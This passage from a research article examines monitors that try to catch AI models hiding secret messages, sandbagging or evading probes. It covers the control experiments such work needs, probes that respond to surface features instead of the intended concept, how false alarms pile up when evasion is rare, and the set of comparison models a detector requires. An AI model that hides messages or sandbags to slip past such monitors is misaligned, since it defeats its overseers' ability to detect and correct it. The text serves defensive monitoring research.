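Each prompt contained a different secret, so these probes couldn't succeed just by recognising a model. A shift that fine-tuning adds equally to all activations can't reveal which secret a prompt contains. This makes the result more convincing than the sandbagging probe's perfect score. But harmless fine-tuning could still make some contents of a prompt easier to read from the activations. For example, a model trained to copy order numbers into its replies might represent short codes more strongly without leaking anything.

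The study had two controls for other explanations. In one, a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions and answers, and the bit probes were still at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 cases. In the other, the researchers scrambled the messages so that nobody could recover the secrets from the text. The secrets generally remained easier to read from the trained models' activations than from the base models' activations, although the bit probes did clearly better in only three of eight cases.

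All of these models still wrote text that depended on the secret, so neither control was a harmless fine-tune. The missing control is a model trained on the same prompts, including the secrets, but with ordinary answers. The later test with restricted prompts also lacks this control, since it compared the evading models only with base models.

Most of the benchmark loss in one version of Ministral came from narrow training rather than from hiding messages. The model lost 19.3 points on average when it trained only on hiding messages, but 4.9 points when a quarter of its data was ordinary. With the ordinary data, it also transmitted complete secrets more often, in 33% of cases instead of 24%.

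Activations can be misleading in the same way. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning left traces in activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces. A signature found in a narrowly trained laboratory model might therefore be absent from a model that evades equally well but had broader training.

### What a probe reads in place of the concept

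A probe can also respond to the wrong feature of the text. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, audited detectors that should judge whether a situation breaks a written rule. They built a simple probe from the difference between average activations on compliant and non-compliant cases, then removed or replaced parts of the input and refitted it:

| What the probe's input contained | AUROC |
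|---|---|
| The situation and the correct rule | 0.952 |
| The situation alone | 0.955 |
| The situation and a rule from another field | 0.955 |
| The correct rule alone | 0.563 |

The rule made no difference. The probe seems to have detected whether a situation sounded like a violation. A direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.914, and a classifier that only counts words reached 0.896.

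To test whether detectors could use the rule, Sadhu and colleagues combined two rules with two situations. In one example, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. Applying simplified checks to a dormant retail account with $2,500 breaks the first rule but complies with the second, and the reverse is true for an institutional account with the same balance. A detector therefore can't predict the answer from the rule or the situation alone.

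On 200 such sets, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54 on three models, which is close to chance. The best newly trained probe reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of the sets, so the task was solvable.

Matched training data don't prevent this problem. Zolfaghari's main experiment compared models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on incorrect answers to the same questions. Probes separated the two groups' activations almost perfectly, but the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded. The same probes had mostly transferred well to questions on other subjects, which is hard to reconcile with a simple dependence on wording, but they can't be relied on to detect dishonesty if they fail on paraphrases.

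### One correct flag in a hundred

Even a detector that responds to evasion itself will produce mostly false alarms if evasion is rare. If one response in 10,000 is evading, and the detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest, it will produce 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones in a million responses, so about one flag in 100 will be correct.

A developer can run a second check on the flagged responses and act only if both detectors agree. The table assumes that every check has the same error rates and that the checks make their mistakes independently:

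| Checks that flag the response | Evading responses | Other responses | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a response is evading by the same ratio:

new odds = old odds × (recall / false positive rate)

Here the ratio is 99%/1%, or 99. The odds of evasion start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 101 after one flag, and are almost even after two. Requiring both flags misses a few evading responses but removes nearly all the false alarms.

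A second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose both checks react to fine-tuning, and the second flags half of the 9,999 harmless responses that the first one flagged. About 5,000 false alarms remain, and only 2% of the remaining flags are correct. A different kind of check, such as running hidden tests on code the model writes, is less likely to share the first one's errors.

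The sandbagging probe is the extreme case. It flagged about 99% of examples on harmless fine-tunes, roughly as many as it could have flagged on a sandbagging model. The ratio is therefore about 1, so a flag on a fine-tuned model doesn't change the odds that the model is sandbagging.

### The comparison a signature needs

A convincing test of a signature compares evading models with several kinds of model that don't evade. Each kind removes a different alternative explanation:

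| Comparison model | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tune on unrelated data | The detector recognises any extra training |
| Fine-tune on the same prompts with ordinary answers | It recognises the topic or format of the training data |
| Model that shows the monitored behaviour openly | It recognises the behaviour, whether or not the model hides it |
| Model that reacts harmlessly to the same cue | It recognises any reaction to the cue |

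Gupta and Jenner's control, which learned to give harmful answers without involving the probe, is an example of the third kind. Where possible, researchers should train both an evading and a non-evading version with each recipe, so that the recipe doesn't predict the answer. Similarly, the two rules didn't predict the answer in the compliance test.

Some studies already use parts of this design. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) trained a single probe on several harmless fine-tunes and several that taught models to communicate in ciphers, then measured its false positives on harmless fine-tunes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) paired nearly all of its harmful training sets with controls that had the same prompts and format. Most of the controls barely changed the models' behaviour, but training a 14-billion-parameter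 model on secure code produced a shift of 0.275, about three times as large as any other control. Testing only the other controls would have underestimated how much harmless training can change a model's behaviour.

The detector should then be tested on training runs and recipes that were not used to build it. The number of runs matters more than the number of questions, because all the responses from one model share the traces of its training. If a detector flags none of five harmless models, its false positive rate across such models could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless models with no false positives.
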